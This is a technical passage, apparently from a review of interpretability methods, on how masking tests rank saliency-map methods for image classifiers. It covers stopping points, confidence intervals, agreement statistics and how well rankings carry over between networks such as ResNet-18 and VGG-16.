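Kapishnikov and colleagues have a different objection to measuring by area, which is that it penalises connected maps. A grainy map can spread its pixels across much of a picture and preserve the picture's edges, while a connected region with as many pixels may show only a patch of fur. The researchers instead plot the score against the compressed file size of the partly restored image, divided by that of the original. This ratio is a rough measure of how much information the restored image contains.

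Compressed file size is a reasonable measure of how much information a network needs, but it also depends on the compression program. A scattered selection creates many small boundaries, which take up space in the file even if they give the network no information. The share of the image masked is easier to interpret in a test of which areas a network uses.

### Where to stop masking

If two masking curves cross, which map does better can depend on where the test stops. A third map ranks the regions B, D, C, A, and its scores are 0.90, 0.75, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.05. The table gives the most-important-first AOPC when the test stops after one, two, three or four regions.

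| Regions masked | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.298 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.450 | 0.310 | 0.408 |

Map 3 does better than map 2 if masking stops after one region, but worse at every later point. Map 2 also starts below the random baseline and ends above it. Map 1's curve never rises above the others, so it does best wherever the test stops.

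Trędowicz and colleagues found such a change on a vision transformer. Their method, SEAMS, searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. They kept the top-ranked pixels, filled in the rest with noisy linear imputation, and recorded the true-class probability as a percentage.

| Method | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept | Whole range, 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
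| DAVE | 56.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 83.1 |

SEAMS leads by a wide margin when only a tenth of the pixels remain, but Integrated Gradients scores best over the whole range. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that most methods recover the original prediction once enough pixels are visible, so their scores barely differ over much of the range. Signed maps also have an advantage because the test masks evidence against the class first.

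A test of whether a small crop is enough should stop at a small crop, while a test of a whole ranking should use the whole range. Researchers should choose the stopping point before seeing the results. Samek and colleagues plot AOPC against the number of steps, so readers can see whether a method's lead depends on the stopping point.

### How certain a difference is

Images vary much more than maps do. Suppose two maps have these AOPCs on four images, the first of which is the four-region example.

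| Image | Map 1 | Map 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| mean | 0.435 | 0.335 | 0.10 |

If the two columns came from different images, the standard error of the mean difference would be about 0.17, larger than the difference itself. But both maps were tested on the same images, so the researcher can subtract within each row first. With $d_i$ as the difference on image $i$ and $s_d$ as the standard deviation of the differences,

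$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.023}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.012$$

Pairing removes the variation that both maps share. Four images are too few for a real study, but this advantage remains in large samples.

A bootstrap interval does not require the differences to follow a normal distribution. The researcher draws $n$ images at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and computes the mean difference. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Each time an image is drawn, its results for both maps must stay together.

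Two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when a paired comparison would show a difference. On the ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Brocki and Chung's gaps for squared SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad × input differ by 0.9, and each has a 95% interval of ±0.8. These intervals overlap, but both methods used the same images, so we would need an interval for the paired difference to tell whether one is better.

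Random fills add another source of variation. If results vary between images with variance $\sigma_I^2$ and between repeated fills of the same image with variance $\sigma_F^2$, the mean over $n$ images with $r$ fills each has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_F^2/r}{n}}$$

If the standard deviation is 0.20 between images and 0.10 between fills, going from one fill to ten on 100 images lowers the standard error from 0.022 to 0.020. Using 200 images with one fill each lowers it to 0.016 with a fifth as many fills. Repeated fills are still useful, but a researcher should average them within each image before computing a confidence interval, because repetitions on the same image aren't independent observations. Samek and colleagues, for example, ran ten repetitions on 5,040 images, which doesn't give them 50,400 independent observations.

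Testing many methods also raises the chance of a false positive. With nine independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%. Trędowicz and colleagues use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of nine p-values with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

In the whole-range test, SEAMS beat Input×Gradient by 0.54 points on one transformer, with a corrected p-value of 0.045. However, the bootstrap interval for the mean difference ran from −0.57 to 1.68, so the test doesn't establish that SEAMS has the higher average. The two results can disagree because the p-value came from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the paired differences by size instead of testing their mean.

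### How consistent rankings are from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues found that AOPC scores varied widely between images, even though the confidence intervals for the average AOPCs were very tight. They tested four saliency methods on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy. The methods were a gradient map, Input×Gradient, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP that shows only positive relevance) and DeepSHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution. They also tested an edge detector that does not use the network.

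To measure whether each image ranked the methods in the same order, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters. Each image acts as a rater:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

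| Test | With edge detector, mean colour | With edge detector, random colours | Without it, mean colour | Without it, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most important first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| most important first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| least important first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| least important first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
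| correlation, one pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value was 0.48, and it depended partly on including an edge detector that was easy to rank.

With two methods and a large set of images, alpha is approximately $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which one method wins. A method that wins on 60% of 10,000 images is clearly ahead overall, yet alpha is only 0.04. For alpha to reach 0.65, the method would have to win on about 90%. An average ranking can therefore be right when alpha is low, but it is then a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image. Some of the disagreement between images may also be real, because one method can be more faithful on some images and less faithful on others.

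The ranking of methods also depended on the masking order. Input×Gradient or DeepSHAP did best when the most important regions were masked first, depending on the fill, but the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least important regions were masked first. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, and filling these areas with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses. An edge detector can therefore do well even though its map reflects nothing about the network.

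For each saliency method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the most-important-first and least-important-first AOPCs across images. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.77. A high AOPC is good in the first order and bad in the second, so images with good results in one order tended to have bad results in the other. Some images probably lose their score easily however the test masks them. Frogs fit this explanation, with better most-important-first results and worse least-important-first results than other classes. Subtracting one AOPC from the other, or comparing saliency maps on the same image, removes much of this effect.

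Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and one dataset, so they present their results as an illustration that such measures can be unreliable, not as a general estimate. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adopted two of their reliability tests, while noting that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

Gomez and Mouchère tried to raise alpha by changing how the network is trained. They trained ResNet-50s on five datasets and ranked 12 saliency methods with eight measures. For one version, they added masked images to the training data and used focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Alpha rose by an average of 0.067 across all datasets and measures. On a set of car photographs, one measure's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but another's fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

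In a deletion test of four masking-based methods on bird images, the share of images on which RISE ranked first increased from about 60% to over 80%. The training masks came from a rough saliency map, the average of the network's last feature maps, so they might favour methods that produce similar maps.

Gomez and Mouchère also estimated how many images a comparison needs to pick the same winner as their full sample with a probability of at least 95%. For Grad-CAM and three related methods, the changed training lowered this from 47.3% of the sample to 28.5%. For the four masking-based methods, it rose from 70.0% to 75.6%. Their full samples had only 100 to 200 images each, and they took the full sample's winner as correct, so the estimate doesn't show whether that sample was large enough to find the best method.

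## Comparing saliency methods on one network

Most masking tests compare several saliency maps on the same network. The rankings go out of date quickly because recent methods, which search directly for masks that change the score, often beat older ones. The early comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the explanations published with them.

### The 2015 comparison

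Samek and colleagues compared gradient maps, deconvolution maps and three versions of LRP. Gradient maps record the size of the derivatives at each pixel. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had checked by covering parts of the image with a grey square, passes the class score backwards through the network and drops negative signals.

The evaluation used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, with small squares covering 15.7% of each image replaced by noise. A network trained on MIT Places classified the MIT Places and SUN397 images, and another network classified the ImageNet images.

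LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution. The gradient came last, and on SUN397 it scored lower than a random order. LRP maps also looked less noisy and made smaller JPEG files, averaging 13 to 14 KB compared with 22 to 25 KB for gradient maps. File size is weak evidence of quality, though, because a blank map would be even smaller.

Samek and colleagues give two reasons for the gradient's poor results. The first is that a gradient describes which small changes to an image of a car would raise or lower the network's score for "car", while LRP divides up the score the network actually gave. The second applies to SUN397, whose images differ from the network's training images.

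The first reason is convincing. Noise changes a square completely, so the fall in score depends on both the pixels' values and the network's sensitivity to them. A gradient map contains only the sensitivity. An unsigned gradient map also can't separate evidence for the class from evidence against it.

The second reason fits the gradient's better results on MIT Places, but it probably explains less. ε-LRP, which is equivalent to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks, did slightly better than the other LRP variant. If the gradients on SUN397 had been little better than noise, multiplying them by the pixel values shouldn't have produced such good maps. The equivalence is only approximate here, because the networks had other kinds of layer and one version of ε-LRP used a large ε. Testing Input×Gradient alongside the plain gradient on SUN397 would show how much of the gap comes from the missing signs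 and pixel values.

### Maximal patch masking

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, introduced a simpler test, in which gradient maps did much better. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, call it maximal patch masking and describe five steps:

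1. Classify the image and record the network's output for the target class.
2. Compute a saliency map for that class.
3. Find the pixel with the highest value in the map.
4. Replace a square patch around that pixel with the dataset's average values.
5. Classify the altered image and record how far the output falls.

Gu and colleagues used a 9×9 patch and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows how much the true class's output fell on average on VGG-16 and on AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

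| Position of the patch | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| random | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| peak of the gradient map | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| peak of the LRP map | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| peak of contrastive LRP, version 1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| peak of contrastive LRP, version 2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| peak of guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The patch covers only 0.16% of a 224×224 image, yet on VGG-16 a patch at the gradient map's peak lowered the output more than four times as much as one at a random position. The gradient also did slightly better than LRP, the reverse of the 2015 order. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because Gu and colleagues used different LRP rules and a different fill, and they tested only the peak. A noisy map can do well on that test even if it ranks the rest of the image badly.

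Guided backpropagation ranked first on VGG-16, although its maps hardly depend on the class. According to Gu and colleagues, they highlight any recognisable object in the foreground. LRP had a similar problem in their experiments, producing almost the same map for zebras and elephants in a photograph of both. They argue that the pattern of active units and the max-pooling choices determine which pixels can receive relevance, and that both are the same for every class. Contrastive LRP therefore computes a second map for everything except the target class and subtracts it from the first.

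A test on the true class may miss this weakness, since most ImageNet photographs have one main object and the true class usually names it. Iwana and colleagues therefore ran the test twice on VGG-16, once for the true class and once for the class with the second-highest probability. They used 50,000 images and patches with sides of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 pixels. They plot the results but don't give exact values.

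SGLRP, Iwana and colleagues' own method, lowered the true class's probability more than LRP and contrastive LRP did at every patch size. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, did slightly better than SGLRP with patches of 5×5 pixels or larger. For the second class, SGLRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than contrastive LRP. Patches at LRP's peak or at a random position raised the second class's probability. Iwana and colleagues infer that these patches tended to cover the main object, which would lower the top class's probability.

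The second target therefore shows whether a map can distinguish one class from another. It also favours SGLRP, which starts its backward pass from the derivatives of the target's probability $p_t$ with respect to the logits. These are $p_t(1-p_t)$ for the target and $-p_t p_n$ for every other class $n$. If the top class has a probability of 0.6, the second 0.3 and all others together 0.1, the values for the second class as target are

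$$0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21, \qquad -0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.18, \qquad -0.3 \times 0.1 = -0.03$$

SGLRP applies most of its subtraction to the main rival class, while contrastive LRP spreads it evenly over the other 999 classes. Since the test also measures the target's probability, SGLRP may do well by marking evidence against the rival. Tracking the target's logit would show whether the masked patch held evidence for the target itself.

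The second class doesn't always correspond to a second object in the image. VGG-16 classified 69.63% of the images correctly, so the second class is the correct one for some of the rest. In a photograph of a single dog, the second class may be a similar breed that shares most of its evidence with the first. Images with two annotated objects would make a cleaner test.

### Methods that optimise the masking score

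Some saliency methods search for the mask with the greatest effect on the score. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two possible aims. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. They train a second network to produce a mask $m$ that does well at both, by minimising

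$$\lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 A(m) - \log p_{\text{keep}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{remove}}^{\lambda_4}$$

The term $A(m)$, the average value of the mask, keeps the region small. $\mathrm{TV}(m)$, the total variation, sums squared differences between neighbouring values, which favours smooth masks. The other two terms use the class's probability when only the region is visible and when only the rest is visible.

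Insertion and deletion tests measure nearly the same two probabilities that the optimisation targets. A good result therefore shows mainly that the optimisation worked, and is much weaker evidence that the map reflects how the network classified the original image.

The optimiser can also exploit the network's weaknesses. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph almost imperceptibly but stops the network from recognising a tabby cat. This mask would score very well on a deletion test while revealing little about which parts of the cat mattered. To make this harder, they favour smooth masks and, during training, fill the masked region with a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

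They also propose a test that needs no fill. It crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the salient region, enlarges the crop to the network's input size and computes

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower is better. A crop of 20% with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50, while the whole image with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.05.

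Cropping avoids artificial edges inside the picture, but methods can still optimise an objective close to the test. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained six versions of a masking network for a ResNet-50, each with a single objective. The version that kept the ResNet-50 fixed and maximised the probability for the visible region had the best cropping score, 0.09 compared with 0.14 to 0.26 for the others. They attribute this to its objective being similar to the test. When they retrained the classifier alongside the masking network, the maps generally located objects better. But they warn that such maps may be unsuitable for interpreting a specific classifier, because they mark regions that any classifier might use.

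*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves directly. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a small network to rank pixels using the classifier's internal activations. At each training step, it keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, for a random $k$, fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and measures the probability of the originally predicted class. The average of this probability over random values of $k$ equals the area under the insertion curve. Selecting the top $k$ pixels has no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the ranking and uses a smooth approximation to update the weights.

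Møller and colleagues compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, scoring each by the area under its insertion curve, using blur, minus the area under its deletion curve, using zeros. Across four networks, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, RISE 0.422, Integrated Gradients 0.374 and the plain gradient 0.294. Although Ra-NEM is optimised for this test, it doesn't always win. It came first on ResNet-50 but only fifth on VGG-16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suspect that Ra-NEM can fall short because it predicts each map in one pass instead of optimising it for the individual image.

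They reason that a method should optimise these areas if they measure faithfulness. That is fair, and an optimised map can also show how far other maps fall short of the best achievable score. But evidence that the areas measure faithfulness must then come from elsewhere.

The circularity is stronger in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026). They train a mask generator and a ResNet-18 together, replacing masked areas with noise, and then test the masks on the same ResNet-18 with the same kind of noise. On 500 ImageNet images, their masks had an insertion area of 57.46% and a deletion area of 16.01%. Occlusion, the only other method in the test, had 57.20% and 18.66%.

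The classifier was trained on noise-masked images, so unfamiliar fill is less of a problem than usual. But its training masks came from the method under test, which gave that method an advantage over Occlusion. The insertion difference is tiny, the curves cross, and Formby and colleagues give no confidence interval. The result suggests that the masks give a smaller deletion area on this classifier, but it doesn't show that they would beat Occlusion on an ordinary ResNet-18.

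### Masks that support a wrong label

A network may give "ship" a high score when only a small region of an image is visible, but this doesn't prove that the visible pixels caused its original answer, because the positions of the grey pixels covering the rest can also influence the network. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) point out in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that a procedure that finds masks for the correct label can also find one for a wrong label. In one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001, yet a mask optimised for "frog" produced an area of 0.71 under the insertion curve for that label.

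The researchers borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it can't prove false ones. Let $f$ be the probability of a label on the intact image and $g$ the area under that label's insertion curve, using a map made for that label and a grey fill. Leaving out small thresholds for near-zero probabilities, the two scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(1, \frac{g}{f}\right) \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{g}\right)$$

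Completeness is low if the map fails to support a label to which the network assigns a high probability, and soundness is low if the map supports a label more strongly than the network does. Gupta and colleagues take the worst score over all labels for each image and then average over the images.

In one example, a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". The table considers only these two labels, and its last two columns come from unrounded values.

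| Method | Area for "desk" | Area for "computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, strong smoothing | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gupta and colleagues, weak smoothing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

Weak smoothing would score better on an ordinary insertion test for "desk", but it also makes the computer's probability look more than twice what the network assigned.

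Restricting the masks is one way to answer the soundness objection. On a ResNet-50 and 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a stronger smoothness penalty raised average soundness from 0.65 to 0.84 and lowered completeness only from 0.87 to 0.84. Optimising a 56×56 mask and enlarging it, instead of optimising all 224×224 values, raised soundness from 0.58 to 0.84.

Gupta and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier that adds up many positive and negative contributions. Even if the total is positive, an unrestricted mask can keep only the negative contributions and support the opposite answer. But suppose the contributions are in random order and the mask has to keep one unbroken run of them. If the run is long enough, its total will almost certainly be positive too, so no such mask supports the opposite answer. This proof covers only linear classifiers,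 but it justifies smoothness without relying on how masks look to people.

A method can also get high soundness just by returning the top label's mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' method does this because it makes only one mask per image. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, soundness rose sharply and worst-case completeness didn't fall. They therefore also measure completeness for incorrect labels with a probability of at least 0.01, which detects methods that take this shortcut.

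A correct map can have low soundness. In the earlier example of a dog and a cat, the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.269 on the intact image, 0.881 with only the cat visible and 0.018 with only the dog visible. With two regions, the insertion area is the average of the probability after revealing one region and the probability after revealing both.

| Map for "cat" | Area | Completeness | Soundness |
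|---|---|---|---|
| cat first | (0.881 + 0.269) / 2 = 0.575 | 1 | 0.47 |
| dog first | (0.018 + 0.269) / 2 = 0.144 | 0.53 | 1 |

The correct map has the worse soundness because hiding the dog removes evidence for a competing class and raises the cat's probability. Soundness is useful for finding masks that create evidence, but a low score on a picture with several objects needs further checking.

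### How to read a win

A higher score is evidence that masking regions in one map's order changes the output more than masking them in another's, for this network, these images and this fill. The score does not show whether the value a map gives each region is accurate. Picard and colleagues found that changing the fill can change how the methods rank on a ResNet-50, so even a large lead may depend on the fill.

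For a method that optimises masks, the best control is a fill that its training never used. Møller and colleagues tested three fills on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, with these results (higher is better):

| Fill in the test | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Ra-NEM performs best with all three fills, but it was also trained with them. The smallest share of an image that has to be masked to change a ResNet-50's prediction was 16.8% for Ra-NEM, 24.2% for RISE and 31.3% for Integrated Gradients. That test also filled the masked regions with zeros, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that Ra-NEM benefits from fills it saw in training.

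Gupta and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They trained one version of their method with grey fill and another with pixels from random images, then ran an insertion test with grey fill. The random-image version scored 0.74 and the grey version 0.65, so the random-image version's good result can't come from training on the fill used in the test. Both versions still optimised the probability that the test measures, so this comparison removes only part of the circularity.

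A map may also score well because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. A random order doesn't control for this, but a blurred spot at the centre of every image does. On Imagenette, such a spot had an insertion score of 0.74, the same as Gupta and colleagues' main method. On Dabkowski and Gal's cropping test, it scored −0.97, beating their own method's −0.85. The spot contains no information about the image or the network, so only matching its score isn't evidence that a method's maps are faithful. In the deletion test, the spot did much worse than a random order (0.66 against 0.45, where lower is better), which is a good reason to report both insertion and deletion scores.

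Researchers can check whether a saliency map depends on the network at all by replacing the network's weights with random ones and computing the map again. Ra-NEM's maps from before and after this change had an average rank correlation of 0.051, so the method probably isn't just outlining objects. RISE and Integrated Gradients also had correlations close to zero, so this control can't explain why Ra-NEM beat them.

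A saliency map that scores poorly may still contain useful information obscured by noise. Møller and colleagues cite earlier work attributing noise in the gradients of convolutional networks to pooling layers. When they filtered out fine-grained noise, the score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.374 to 0.407, and the score for the plain gradient rose from 0.294 to 0.308. They present these as ResNet-50 results, but the unfiltered scores are identical to the two methods' averages over four networks. The same table gives Ra-NEM 0.607, well above its four-network average of 0.494. If the table mixes averages with results for one network, the reported benefit of filtering and Ra-NEM's reported lead could both be wrong. Running every method on one network, with and without the same filter, would show how much of Ra-NEM's lead comes from smoother maps.

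## Whether the same saliency methods win on every network

Most people who need a saliency map use a network that no published comparison has tested. A published ranking helps them only if the same methods would perform best on their network.

Researchers can check whether the same methods win by running the masking test on several networks with the same regions, fill and stopping point, using images that all the networks classify correctly. They then rank the methods on each network and compare the rankings. Ranks are easier to compare than raw scores because a network that is highly sensitive to any mask can raise every method's AOPC without changing the methods' order.

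### Spearman's rank correlation

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose five methods have these AOPCs on two networks:

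| Method | AOPC, network 1 | AOPC, network 2 | Rank, network 1 | Rank, network 2 | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.28 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.35 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only five methods were ranked. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 agree at least this well with any given ranking, so a random order would do so 6.7% of the time.

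The correlation also ignores the size of the gaps, so swapping A with B lowers $\rho$ by 0.1, as does swapping C with D. A and B are nearly tied on both networks, so their swap may be noise. C leads D by 0.10 on one network and trails by 0.07 on the other, so their swap is much harder to dismiss as noise.

### Meta-Rank

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such a comparison in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using their Meta-Rank benchmark. They tested eight methods: the gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, which traces how a unit's activation differs from its value for a reference image. They removed pixels in both orders and ranked the methods by the area under the network's accuracy curve.

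The study covers six convolutional networks and four datasets, but not every combination of them.

| Dataset | Networks tested |
|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 (images of land from above) | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2, DenseNet-121 |
| Food-101 | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |

These 13 pairs and two masking orders give 26 test cases, out of a possible 48. The published correlations use only the three networks that were paired with all of the first three datasets. Duan and colleagues call a correlation strong above 0.8, moderate between 0.6 and 0.8, and weak below that.

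| What differs between the two rankings | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| network | 18 | 2 |
| dataset | 18 | 5 |
| masking order | 9 | 0 |

Of the nine combinations of two networks and a dataset, only ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101 showed a strong correlation between the networks, and they did so in both masking orders.

Some methods' rankings changed a lot between networks or datasets. On ImageNet, LRP came last on Inception-v4 when the most important pixels were masked first, but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided backpropagation did very well on VGG-19 with ImageNet but came third from last on VGG-19 with Food-101.

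A correlation threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. Two random rankings would exceed it only about 1% of the time, and would exceed 0.6 about 6% of the time. A moderate correlation therefore still suggests some real agreement, so the 16 of 18 pairs of rankings that didn't exceed 0.8 may still be related. But because only 2 pairs did, the exact order of methods can't be expected to carry over from one network to another.

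Duan and colleagues trained the networks for Food-101 and NWPU-RESISC45 themselves but downloaded trained ones for ImageNet, so comparisons between either dataset and ImageNet involve different training procedures as well as different pictures.

Rankings agreed much better within one training run. Duan and colleagues saved a ResNet-18 at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and ranked the methods at each point. In both masking orders, the final ranking differed in one place from the rankings at epochs 100 and 150. It differed slightly more from the ranking at epoch 50, with two differences when the least important pixels were masked first. If one difference means that two neighbouring methods swapped places, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.976.

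This stability makes it less likely that the rankings are mostly noise, because small changes to the weights would shuffle noisy rankings. But saved copies from one run share a starting point and most of what the network has learned, so they don't show how much the ranking would change if someone retrained the same architecture from a different random start. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between ResNet-18 and VGG-19 comes from their architectures.

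### ROAD in the same benchmark

Duan and colleagues then repeated part of the test with ROAD, which fills masked pixels by noisy interpolation from their neighbours. They picked four cases at random: ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each in both masking orders. None of the correlations between these cases was strong, and they conclude that ROAD is no more consistent than plain removal.

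Of the six pairs among the four cases, two differ only in masking order, and the other four differ in both network and dataset. No pair differs only in network, so the experiment can't show whether ROAD makes rankings carry over between networks.

The result also conflicts less with the original ROAD study than it seems to. Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the masking orders, which was a success only compared with 0.01 for a mean-colour fill. Duan and colleagues would call 0.58 weak, and counting only correlations above 0.8 would hide an improvement from 0.01 to 0.58.

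### Merging rankings that disagree

Duan and colleagues respond to the disagreement by merging all 26 rankings into one. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, they compute the share $P$ of test cases in which $p$ ranks higher. They turn this into log-odds and look for scores $\kappa$ whose differences match:

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A method that beats another in 20 of the 26 cases should therefore score log(20/6), or 1.20, higher. The resulting leaderboard is:

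| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| deconvolution | −3.97 |

The scores add up to zero, so a positive score only means that a method did better than the average of these eight. Duan and colleagues did not include a random order, so the leaderboard doesn't show which methods beat chance. Input×Gradient leads Integrated Gradients by 0.25, which is close to a tie because it corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, or 14 or 15 out of 26. LRP's low rank applies only to the version they used, since the ε-LRP variant would match Input×Gradient in ReLU networks.

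Eight methods give 28 equations for eight scores, and in general no set of scores satisfies them all. For example, if three test cases rank methods A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B in two of the three cases, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The equations then require A to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best compromise gives all three a score of zero, as if they had tied in every case. The log-odds are also infinite when one method beats another in every case, so the calculation needs a correction for such pairs.

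Merging is sound for finding which method would win most often on test cases drawn at random from these 26. But the mix of cases is arbitrary. Eight use ResNet-18, only 2 use ResNet-50, and 10 use NWPU-RESISC45. A different mix could change the order of methods with close scores.

Duan and colleagues also expect the bias from masking to be "more neutralized" as the cases become more varied. This can happen only if the bias favours different methods in different cases. The linear example in the discussion of fills suggests that Input×Gradient gets an advantage when removed pixels are set to zero. If every case uses that fill, merging the cases would preserve the advantage.

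A merged score hides how much a method's rank varies, which is what a reader with one particular network most needs to know. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) also merges ranks, because its measures have different scales, but it calculates the median and standard deviation of the ranks as well as their mean. A method that always comes third has the same mean rank as one that alternates between first and fifth, but only the consistent one is a safe choice for an untested network.

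### VGG-16 and ResNet-50

In their review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek and colleagues compared three methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and offered a reason for the difference they found. The methods were occlusion with 32×32-pixel patches, LRP, and a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over five random starting images. The researchers masked pixels starting with the most important and filled them in with a simple inpainting program.

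All three did much better than a random order on both networks. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's simpler structure. They argue that relevance passes back more easily through the standard pooling VGG-16 uses to shrink its feature maps than through the position-skipping convolutions ResNet-50 uses instead.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The two networks also differ in depth, skip connections and batch normalisation. A steeper curve on VGG-16 might also mean that VGG-16 reacts more strongly to the fill, whichever saliency map is used, so LRP's position relative to the other two methods is better evidence than the steepness of its curve.

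The same review contains another clue. It gives the average size of each map as a compressed JPEG file, in bytes:

| Network | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 698 | 5,795 | 1,828 |
| ResNet-50 | 694 | 5,978 | 2,928 |

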